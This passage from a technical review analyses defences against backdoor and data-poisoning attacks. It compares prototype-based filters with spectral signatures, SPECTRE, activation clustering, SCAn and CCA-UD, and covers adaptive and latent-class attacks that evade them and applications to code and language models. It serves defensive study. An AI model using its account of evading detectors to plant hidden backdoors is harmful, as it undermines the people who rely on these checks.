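Poisoned images that collapse towards the target class are hard to filter, but the collapse doesn't harm PGBD. If triggered images end up close to the target prototype, the vector V_c is an even better guide to the trigger's effect. This may explain why PGBD did well against an attack designed to hide poisoned images among clean ones. When that attack used a BadNets trigger, PGBD reduced its success rate from 98 to 0.3 percent with no drop in accuracy. However, the attack targets defences that look for separate clusters, not the directions PGBD uses. *Plato's Form* (2026) applies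 a related idea to language models, with prototypes that represent backdoors instead of classes.

### If the clean examples are poisoned

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, put poisoned examples into the supposedly clean sets of five defences.

| Defence | Bad examples in the clean set | Measure | Pure set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | 1 of 100 | Poison detected | 99.95% | 3% |
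| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUC | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 13% | 82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 19% | 63% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91% | 82% |

Zeng and colleagues say that the defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1 percent of the supposedly clean set is poisoned. Their figures support this for some of the defences, but the set contained 3 percent poison for Neural Cleanse and 20 percent false labels for MW-Net.

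None of the five uses class prototypes, and Guo and colleagues varied the size of their clean set but not its purity. PGRL's formulas suggest that a poisoned reference image would affect its two tests very differently. One poisoned image among ten moves the mean only a tenth of the way toward that image, so the agreement test should hardly change. The distance test uses the nearest reference image. If poisoned images form a compact group and one of them is among the references, all the others lie close to it and get full weight. Against the corner pattern and the frequency attack, PGRL would then have to rely on the agreement test, which found at most 5 percent of the poison. Measuring the distance to the third-nearest reference image would tolerate two poisoned references but produce more false positives in small subgroups.

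Reference images chosen at random may include poisoned ones. Suppose a clean-label attacker has altered 150 CIFAR-10 images, or 3 percent of the target class, and the defender picks ten images of that class at random. The chance of including at least one poisoned image is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percent. Inspecting the images helps little. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a finding by Zeng and colleagues that professional annotators missed over 86 percent of poison that leaves labels intact. If inspectors miss 86 percent and never reject a clean image, the chance falls only to 23 percent.

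Inspectors are much better at spotting false labels, so a clean set chosen by eye is safer against dirty-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues also propose an automatic alternative. It splits the data so that a model trained on one part predicts the other as badly as possible, on the theory that poisoned data follow a different distribution. They report that it selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks.

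### If the clean examples are unrepresentative

Defenders can take their own photographs, as Qi and colleagues suggest, so that the attacker can't tamper with them. But these photographs may differ from the training data in lighting, background or choice of subject, and a clean aeroplane image that resembles none of the ten references could get a negative weight.

Even a random sample can miss small subgroups. A sample of ten images has a 35 percent chance of containing none from a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the class, and a 60 percent chance if the subgroup makes up a twentieth. The model would then unlearn some of the rare images that are most useful for training it.

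SAGE, by Han and colleagues, provides some evidence on how much coverage matters. Its default reference set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images: two clean images from each class and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A network trained on other data measures how similar each training image is to these 22. SAGE then averages the reference images' labels (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), weighted by similarity, and removes the training image if the result is at least 0.5.

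SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when the clean references covered all classes equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues drew them at random without regard to class. The main results, which also used balanced references, imply about 270 to 505 wrong removals, still far fewer than with random references. If the references contain no clean frog, an ordinary frog image may well have a poisoned image as its closest match.

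In tests on attacks without a trigger, which make the model misclassify one particular test image, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average, and two confirmed poisoned images were enough for most of this result. A confirmed poisoned image shows the defender where to look for more poison, while a set of clean images shows only where ordinary data lie, so every unusual image looks suspicious. This works only if the remaining poison resembles the confirmed examples. With SAGE, four clean-label backdoor attacks still succeeded 13 to 46 percent of the time, down from 90 percent or more.

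## When does prototype consistency fail?

Attackers have had little time to study ProtoGuard-SL, but years to study older detectors that look for poison in the representations of a class. Those detectors work well against many attacks but fail badly against ones designed to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones. Prototype scores can also fail when no one has tried to disguise the poison, for instance when a class is naturally varied or has few examples, or when the network has barely begun to learn.

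### Five earlier detectors

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which a class varies most. A group of poisoned examples far from the clean ones adds a lot of variation along the line between the two groups. For each class, the method takes four steps:

1. It subtracts the class mean μ from every representation *h*.
2. It finds the direction *v* with the greatest variance.
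3. It gives each example the score ((*h* − μ)·*v*)².
4. It removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the defender believes are poisoned.

Tran and colleagues prove that this method works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least 6σ²/π, where π is the poisoned share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction. The guarantee requires the means to be 7.7σ apart if a tenth of the class is poisoned, and 14.1σ apart if 3 percent is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it suggests that a smaller group of poisoned examples has to be farther away for the method to find it. In their main CIFAR-10 tests with 500 mislabelled images in one class, at most seven remained after filtering.

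The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose the clean images of a class have a variance of 1 in their most varied direction and 0.1 in the direction of the poison. If 3 percent of the class is poisoned and lies 5 units away, the poison adds 0.03 × 0.97 × 5², or about 0.73, to the variance in its own direction. The total of 0.83 is still below 1, so spectral signatures would score the examples along the wrong direction.

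*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by estimating the mean and covariance of the clean data with methods that resist outliers. It then rescales the representations so that the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance in the direction of the poison becomes 0.83/0.1, or 8.3, and stands out. The final score, taken from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), is (*h* − μ)ᵀ*U*(*h* − μ). The matrix *U* gives most weight to directions with unusually high variance, so the score can combine several suspicious directions. Hayase and colleagues claim that SPECTRE removes the backdoor completely whenever one of their benchmark attacks succeeds.

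Activation clustering looks for two groups instead of a direction. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reduce each example's last-hidden-layer activations to ten numbers and split each class in two with *k*-means clustering. This produces two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender needs another test. The defender can suspect a cluster that is much smaller than the other or check the silhouette coefficient. The most reliable test in their experiments was to retrain the network without one cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. The retrained network mostly assigns clean examples to their labeled class and poisoned examples to the class they came from.

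*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents SCAn, which also looks for two groups but uses information from all the classes. SCAn treats each representation as the sum of an identity shared by the whole class and a variation, such as pose or lighting, that follows the same distribution in every class. It estimates how much variation is normal from a small clean dataset, then measures how much better two centres fit a class than one does.

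Suppose the normal variance is 1 and a class has 90 examples near 0 and 10 near 4. Their common mean is 0.4. Using two centres instead of one lowers the total squared distance by 90 × 0.4² + 10 × 3.6², or 144. SCAn flags a class if this reduction is far larger than is typical for a class. SCAn still worked when the clean dataset was 0.3 percent the size of the whole dataset, and when up to 17 percent of the supposedly clean images were contaminated.

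*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) presents CCA-UD, which tests how a deviation changes the network's predictions. CCA-UD splits a class into as many dense clusters as it finds and subtracts the centroid of a few clean images of that class from each cluster's centroid. It then adds the resulting vector to the representations of clean images from other classes. If the network now assigns many of these images to the class under inspection, the cluster is probably poisoned, because its deviation acts like a trigger. A harmless deviation, such as the difference between aeroplanes on the ground and ordinary aeroplanes, should not cause the network to classify a cat as an aeroplane.

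None of the five compares an example with the prototypes of all classes, as ProtoGuard-SL does. When Shui and colleagues removed this comparison from ProtoGuard-SL, the attack success rate rose from 5 to 34 percent for the SplitNN attack and from 3 to 21 percent for BadVFL. A trigger at right angles to all the prototypes barely changes ProtoGuard-SL's deviation score, but CCA-UD can detect such a trigger if it changes the prediction.

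### Attacks that reduce the separation

Tang and colleagues developed SCAn after finding a weakness in earlier detectors. Their attack, TaCT, plants a backdoor that works only on images from chosen classes, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. They set activation clustering to catch 95 percent of the poisoned classes. At that setting, it flagged no clean classes under conventional attacks, but under TaCT it flagged 77.5 percent of them on traffic signs and 21.1 percent on CIFAR-10. SCAn flagged 0.15 percent on traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10.

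Qi and colleagues' study of latent separability is the main test of this whole family of detectors. They poisoned 150 CIFAR-10 images, 0.3 percent of the training set, and compared six published attacks with two of their own. Both new attacks weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, which leads the network to combine the trigger with the image's ordinary content. The next table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

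| Attack | Silhouette coefficient | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by image) | 0.44 | 88 | 31 | 63 | 100 |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| ISSBA (trigger varies, nearly invisible) | 0.39 | 64 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| TaCT | 0.29 | 63 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended | 0.26 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
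| Adaptive blended | 0.11 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Adaptive patch | 0.09 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison in the six published attacks but almost none in the two new adaptive attacks. After the researchers retrained the model on the filtered data, the adaptive attacks still succeeded 69 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 77 and 98 percent without a defence.

These failures are more serious because the test favoured the defences. Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the expected amount of poison as an input. They also trained each model with and without data augmentation and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

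SPECTRE probably found none of the poison because it picked the wrong class. It removes 225 images from the single class that looks most suspicious, and removing that many at random from the target class would have caught about 4 percent of the poison. Spectral signatures is usually the weaker method, but it filters every class and so can't make this mistake. This may be why it did slightly better against both adaptive attacks.

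Detection also depends on the number of poisoned images. When Qi and colleagues doubled that number to 300 in the ordinary blended attack, the share of poisoned images removed rose from 0 to 85 percent for activation clustering and from 0 to 95 percent for SCAn. This fits Guo and colleagues' criticism that *k*-means works poorly when one cluster is much smaller than the other. But using less poison isn't enough to make an attack hard to detect, since SPECTRE still removed 84 percent of the poisoned images when the ordinary blended attack used only 50.

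The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images, probably because the network benefits from learning such a frequent pattern separately. Even at 150 images, a simple linear classifier that Qi and colleagues trained with labels showing which images were poisoned could partly separate clean from poisoned representations, so the detectors had missed a remaining difference. Detection also depended on the choice of network. Spectral signatures removed 59 and 53 percent of the adaptive poison in a VGG-16 network, but only about 3 percent in a MobileNet.

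Most other kinds of defence in the study also performed poorly. After fine-pruning, which switches off neurons that clean images rarely activate, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded 77.5 and 99.5 percent of the time. Neural Cleanse stopped the patch attack but not the blended one, which succeeded 72 percent of the time. NAD did best, reducing the two attacks' success rates to 10 and 20 percent, but it also lowered accuracy from about 92 to 81 percent.

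The same detectors sometimes miss ordinary attacks too. On German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed all the BadNets poison but none of the poison from the dynamic, TaCT and blended attacks. SCAn also missed all the TaCT and blended poison. Qi and colleagues did not investigate why. The dataset has 43 classes of very different sizes, so SPECTRE may again have picked the wrong class. A strong result on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how a detector will do on other datasets.

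### What carries over to prototype scores

This study did not include ProtoGuard-SL, so its performance against the adaptive attacks can only be guessed. It may do better than clustering if the attacker changes labels. An image of a ship labelled "aeroplane" still contains a ship, and an attack that makes the network use this content may leave the representation partly ship-like. Poisoned ships, cats and trucks would then scatter in different directions, making them hard to find as a cluster. But each would resemble the prototype of its true class, and a comparison with all the prototypes should detect this. Prototype-Guided Robust Learning, which uses clean prototypes, found 86 to 96 percent of the poison in an adaptive blended attack.

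This argument fails in split learning, because the attacker there can't change labels. A poisoned image of an aeroplane still shows an aeroplane, so it has no other class to resemble. Spectral signatures, another detection method, did badly against an older attack that also left labels unchanged. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that the method flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. A random choice would have found about 15 of the poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the method found none, even though it only had to search the poisoned class. The poisoned images must have been closer to the middle of the class than many clean ones, at least in the direction that the method examines. If poisoned examples also had lower deviation scores than many clean ones, the filter would remove those clean examples first.

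ProtoGuard-SL offers some protection by removing half of every class. If its ranking were no better than random, about 75 of 150 poisoned images would remain. That is probably too many, because the ordinary blended attack succeeded 70 percent of the time with only 50 images. An attack may need a different number of poisoned examples in split learning, where the attacker controls only part of each example.

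### Classes with several natural subgroups

A class that contains very different things could look poisoned even when it is clean. In early tests, however, detection still worked well on such classes. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and added cars labeled as pets. Spectral signatures removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. Chen and colleagues merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Activation clustering separated clean from poisoned images with 99.9 percent accuracy. It also made no errors on a class of traffic signs that ranged from pedestrian crossings to road dips.

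Chen and colleagues suggest that this works because the network had to learn to tell a 6 from a 7, but not a 7 from an 8, which were both in the merged class. Neural collapse supports this explanation, since it draws the members of a class together regardless of what they show.

However, separating a known mixture is easier than deciding whether a class is a mixture. In the same experiments, the varied class of warning signs had a silhouette coefficient of 0.09 both with and without poison. One poisoned class of digits scored 0.10, lower than the 0.11 of three clean classes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports the same problem in a test that added triggered images to some sets of clean images but not others. Many of the clean sets had higher silhouette coefficients than the contaminated ones. Guo and colleagues say that clean classes split into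 several clusters in practice, which is why CCA-UD tests each cluster separately.

ProtoGuard-SL removes the same share of a class whether or not the class is poisoned. This avoids having to determine which classes are poisoned, but it may remove an entire subgroup. Suppose 1,500 of 5,000 aeroplane pictures show planes on the ground, and all of these have higher deviation scores than the rest. With the default setting, the filter removes 2,499 pictures, including every plane on the ground. The model could then become much worse at recognising such planes while its overall accuracy hardly changed. The results on merged classes are only limited evidence against this risk, because they come from layers near the output. In split learning, the server filters embeddings from an earlier layer, where natural subgroups are likely to be farther apart.

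### Rare and mislabelled examples

A filter can remove rare examples just as it can remove subgroups, but the loss is harder to notice. If only 50 of the 5,000 aeroplanes are seaplanes, the filter could remove all 50 from the training data and no ordinary test would show it. A filter can also discard a lot of difficult but typical data, as the frozen-network filter of Lin and colleagues did on CIFAR-100.

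Accidental labelling mistakes look much like dirty-label poison. A ship mislabelled as an aeroplane resembles the ship prototype, so it should get a high deviation score. Removing it does no harm and may help, but it uses up part of a fixed quota. With α = 0.05, the filter removes 249 images from a class of 5,000. If 150 mislabelled images score higher than the poison, the filter can remove at most 99 poisoned images. A defender who wants to keep more data by lowering α therefore needs cleaner labels. Relabelling can be a better remedy than removal. Chen and colleagues repaired a backdoored digit classifier by giving the poisoned images their true labels and continuing the training. This took 14 passes through the relabelled images alone, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for training from scratch.

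### Small classes

A median is less accurate when it comes from fewer examples. If a coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the typical error of its median is about 1.25σ/√*n*, which is 0.02σ for a class of 5,000 and 0.28σ for a class of 20. The error for the class of 20 is about as large as the worst shift an attacker could cause by poisoning 18 percent of a large class. Over 512 independent coordinates, this error moves the prototype by about 6.3σ. All members share the same inaccurate prototype, so their ranking may suffer less than one would expect from an error this large.

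Little published work isolates the effect of class size. Some loosely related evidence comes from dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a small number of synthetic images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested the detector SPECTRE on only the poisoned class of such sets. SPECTRE worked well in one test on house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50 percent on STL10, a collection of photographs. Synthetic images differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so class size may not be the reason.

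Detectors that look for a poisoned group also need enough poisoned samples to find it. According to Tang and colleagues, when SCAn examines new images one at a time, it needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect further ones.

### Early training

At the start of training, the network cannot yet tell the classes apart, so all the prototypes point in nearly the same direction. For example, an embedding halfway between the prototypes of two classes might be compared with the reference pattern of an embedding exactly at the first prototype.

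| Angle between the prototypes | Consistency vector | Reference pattern | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | 0.77 |
| 30° | (0.97, 0.97) | (1, 0.87) | 0.11 |
| 10° | (0.996, 0.996) | (1, 0.985) | 0.01 |

In the last row, a tiny amount of random variation would hide the deviation. Because the filter uses only ranks, it would still remove half of every class, but poisoning would have little effect on which half.

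Shui and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests, where the malicious client started poisoning in round 20 of 80, but a real attacker could start in the first round. A defender could wait a few rounds before filtering, but the network might learn the backdoor in the meantime. Prototype-Guided Robust Learning flagged most of the clean images when it ran without the step that spreads its pseudo-labels over the classes.

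### Poison from a class the model does not know

A deviation score compares each example with the known classes, so it is unclear what happens when the poison belongs to none of them. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, June 2026) describes such a case. The attacker adds examples of an undeclared class to the training data and labels them as a known class. The model then treats the undeclared class as a variety of the known one. The attack uses no trigger. For instance, an access-control system could learn to accept a kind of person or object that its owner has never considered.

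To test this, they treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the unknown class and moved all its training images into one of the other nine, the target class. The 90 resulting models assigned 93.4 percent of new images from the unknown class to the target class. Their accuracy on the known classes averaged 93.0 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for clean models, so a defender who tests only on known classes would find nothing wrong. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2 percent of the time.

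In this attack, a prototype filter's consistency vector has no entry for the unknown class, so it can't show what the poisoned example really resembles. In the earlier four-coordinate example, a clean member of class 1 with an odd background had the consistency vector (0.70, 0.10, 0.10) and a deviation score of 0.29. An example from an unknown class could have the same vector, and then no threshold could remove it and keep the clean one.

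The amount of poison is also a problem, because moving 5,000 images into a class that already has 5,000 makes half of the class poison, and the median breaks down at that point. The median would be more reliable with less poison, but Yang and colleagues don't report how well the attack works with smaller amounts.

Their defence inspects the trained model and doesn't need the training data. It builds on *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which helps existing detectors by suppressing the normal features of a suspected target class during the search for a trigger. The new version suppresses the features of every known class:

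1. From 30 clean images per class, it learns which features the model needs to recognise that class, and averages them into a centroid μ_k for each class *k*.
2. It starts with a random image *z* and computes *C*(*z*), the average over all known classes of the cosine similarity between the image's representation and μ_k, counting negative values as 0.
3. It gradually changes *z* to make *C*(*z*) + β*H*(*z*) as small as possible. *H*(*z*) is high when the model is unsure how to classify the image, and β is a small weight.
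4. It repeats the search from 64 random starting points and keeps only the images that the model classifies with high confidence.
5. It raises an alarm if the lowest remaining *C*(*z*) is below a threshold, and names the predicted class as the target.

The search is for an image that resembles none of the known classes but that the model still confidently assigns to one of them. Such images should be hard to find in a clean model. The search therefore covers directions that a consistency vector mostly does not capture.

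| Detector | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| MMBD | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Subspace method | 0.89 | 0.77 |

A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target class, which helps explain how an AUC can be below 0.5. The two competing methods look for triggers, so their poor results are unsurprising. The estimates are rather uncertain because each dataset had only ten clean models for comparison.

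The final images can help a person check an alarm. When aeroplanes were the unknown class, many images contained cross-like shapes that resembled a fuselage and wings. But the method doesn't identify the poisoned training examples. A defender with the training data would still have to search the target class for them, and could use the recovered image as a guide. Yang and colleagues suggest combining their score with clustering for this, but they don't test the combination or any prototype filter.

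### Tasks without fixed classes

The methods described so far depend on labels that many examples share. Text can have such labels. Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", after adding a signature to some positive reviews and labelling them negative. It found all the poisoned reviews without error. But when a model writes a summary or answers a question, nearly every correct output is different. If each output counts as its own class, each class has one member, so the prototype is identical to that member and the deviation is always zero.

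Treating the whole dataset as one class avoids this, but it makes the poison harder to find. Suppose 1 percent of a dataset is poisoned. If the dataset has ten equal classes and all the poison is in one, it makes up about a tenth of that class, and the guarantee for spectral signatures requires a distance of 7.7 standard deviations. Without classes, the poison share is only 1 percent, and the required distance is 24.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation will also be larger, because the data include every topic and style.

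Prototype consistency may fail in a language model if each word in its fixed vocabulary is treated as a class with its own prototype. Passages in which the next word is "the" have little else in common, so there is no reason to expect their representations to agree closely. A backdoor may also change the meaning of a whole answer without making any single word unusual.

Research on code models has adapted the older detectors instead. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes a version of activation clustering that collects the last hidden layer's output for every example and tries to separate clean examples from poisoned ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to code models, but still computes a separate mean for each label. Some defence is clearly needed, since every attack configuration in that paper succeeded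 100 percent of the time, even with a poison rate of 1 percent.

Other methods replace the class with a different reference group. CASCADE compares captions with a set of likely poisoned ones, and IDEA compares the steps of a computer-using agent with steps from clean runs. Both depend on a regularity in the reference group, such as the similar wording of poisoned captions. For open-ended writing, a defender would first have to find a comparable regularity. There seems to be no published test of a prototype filter on this kind of task.
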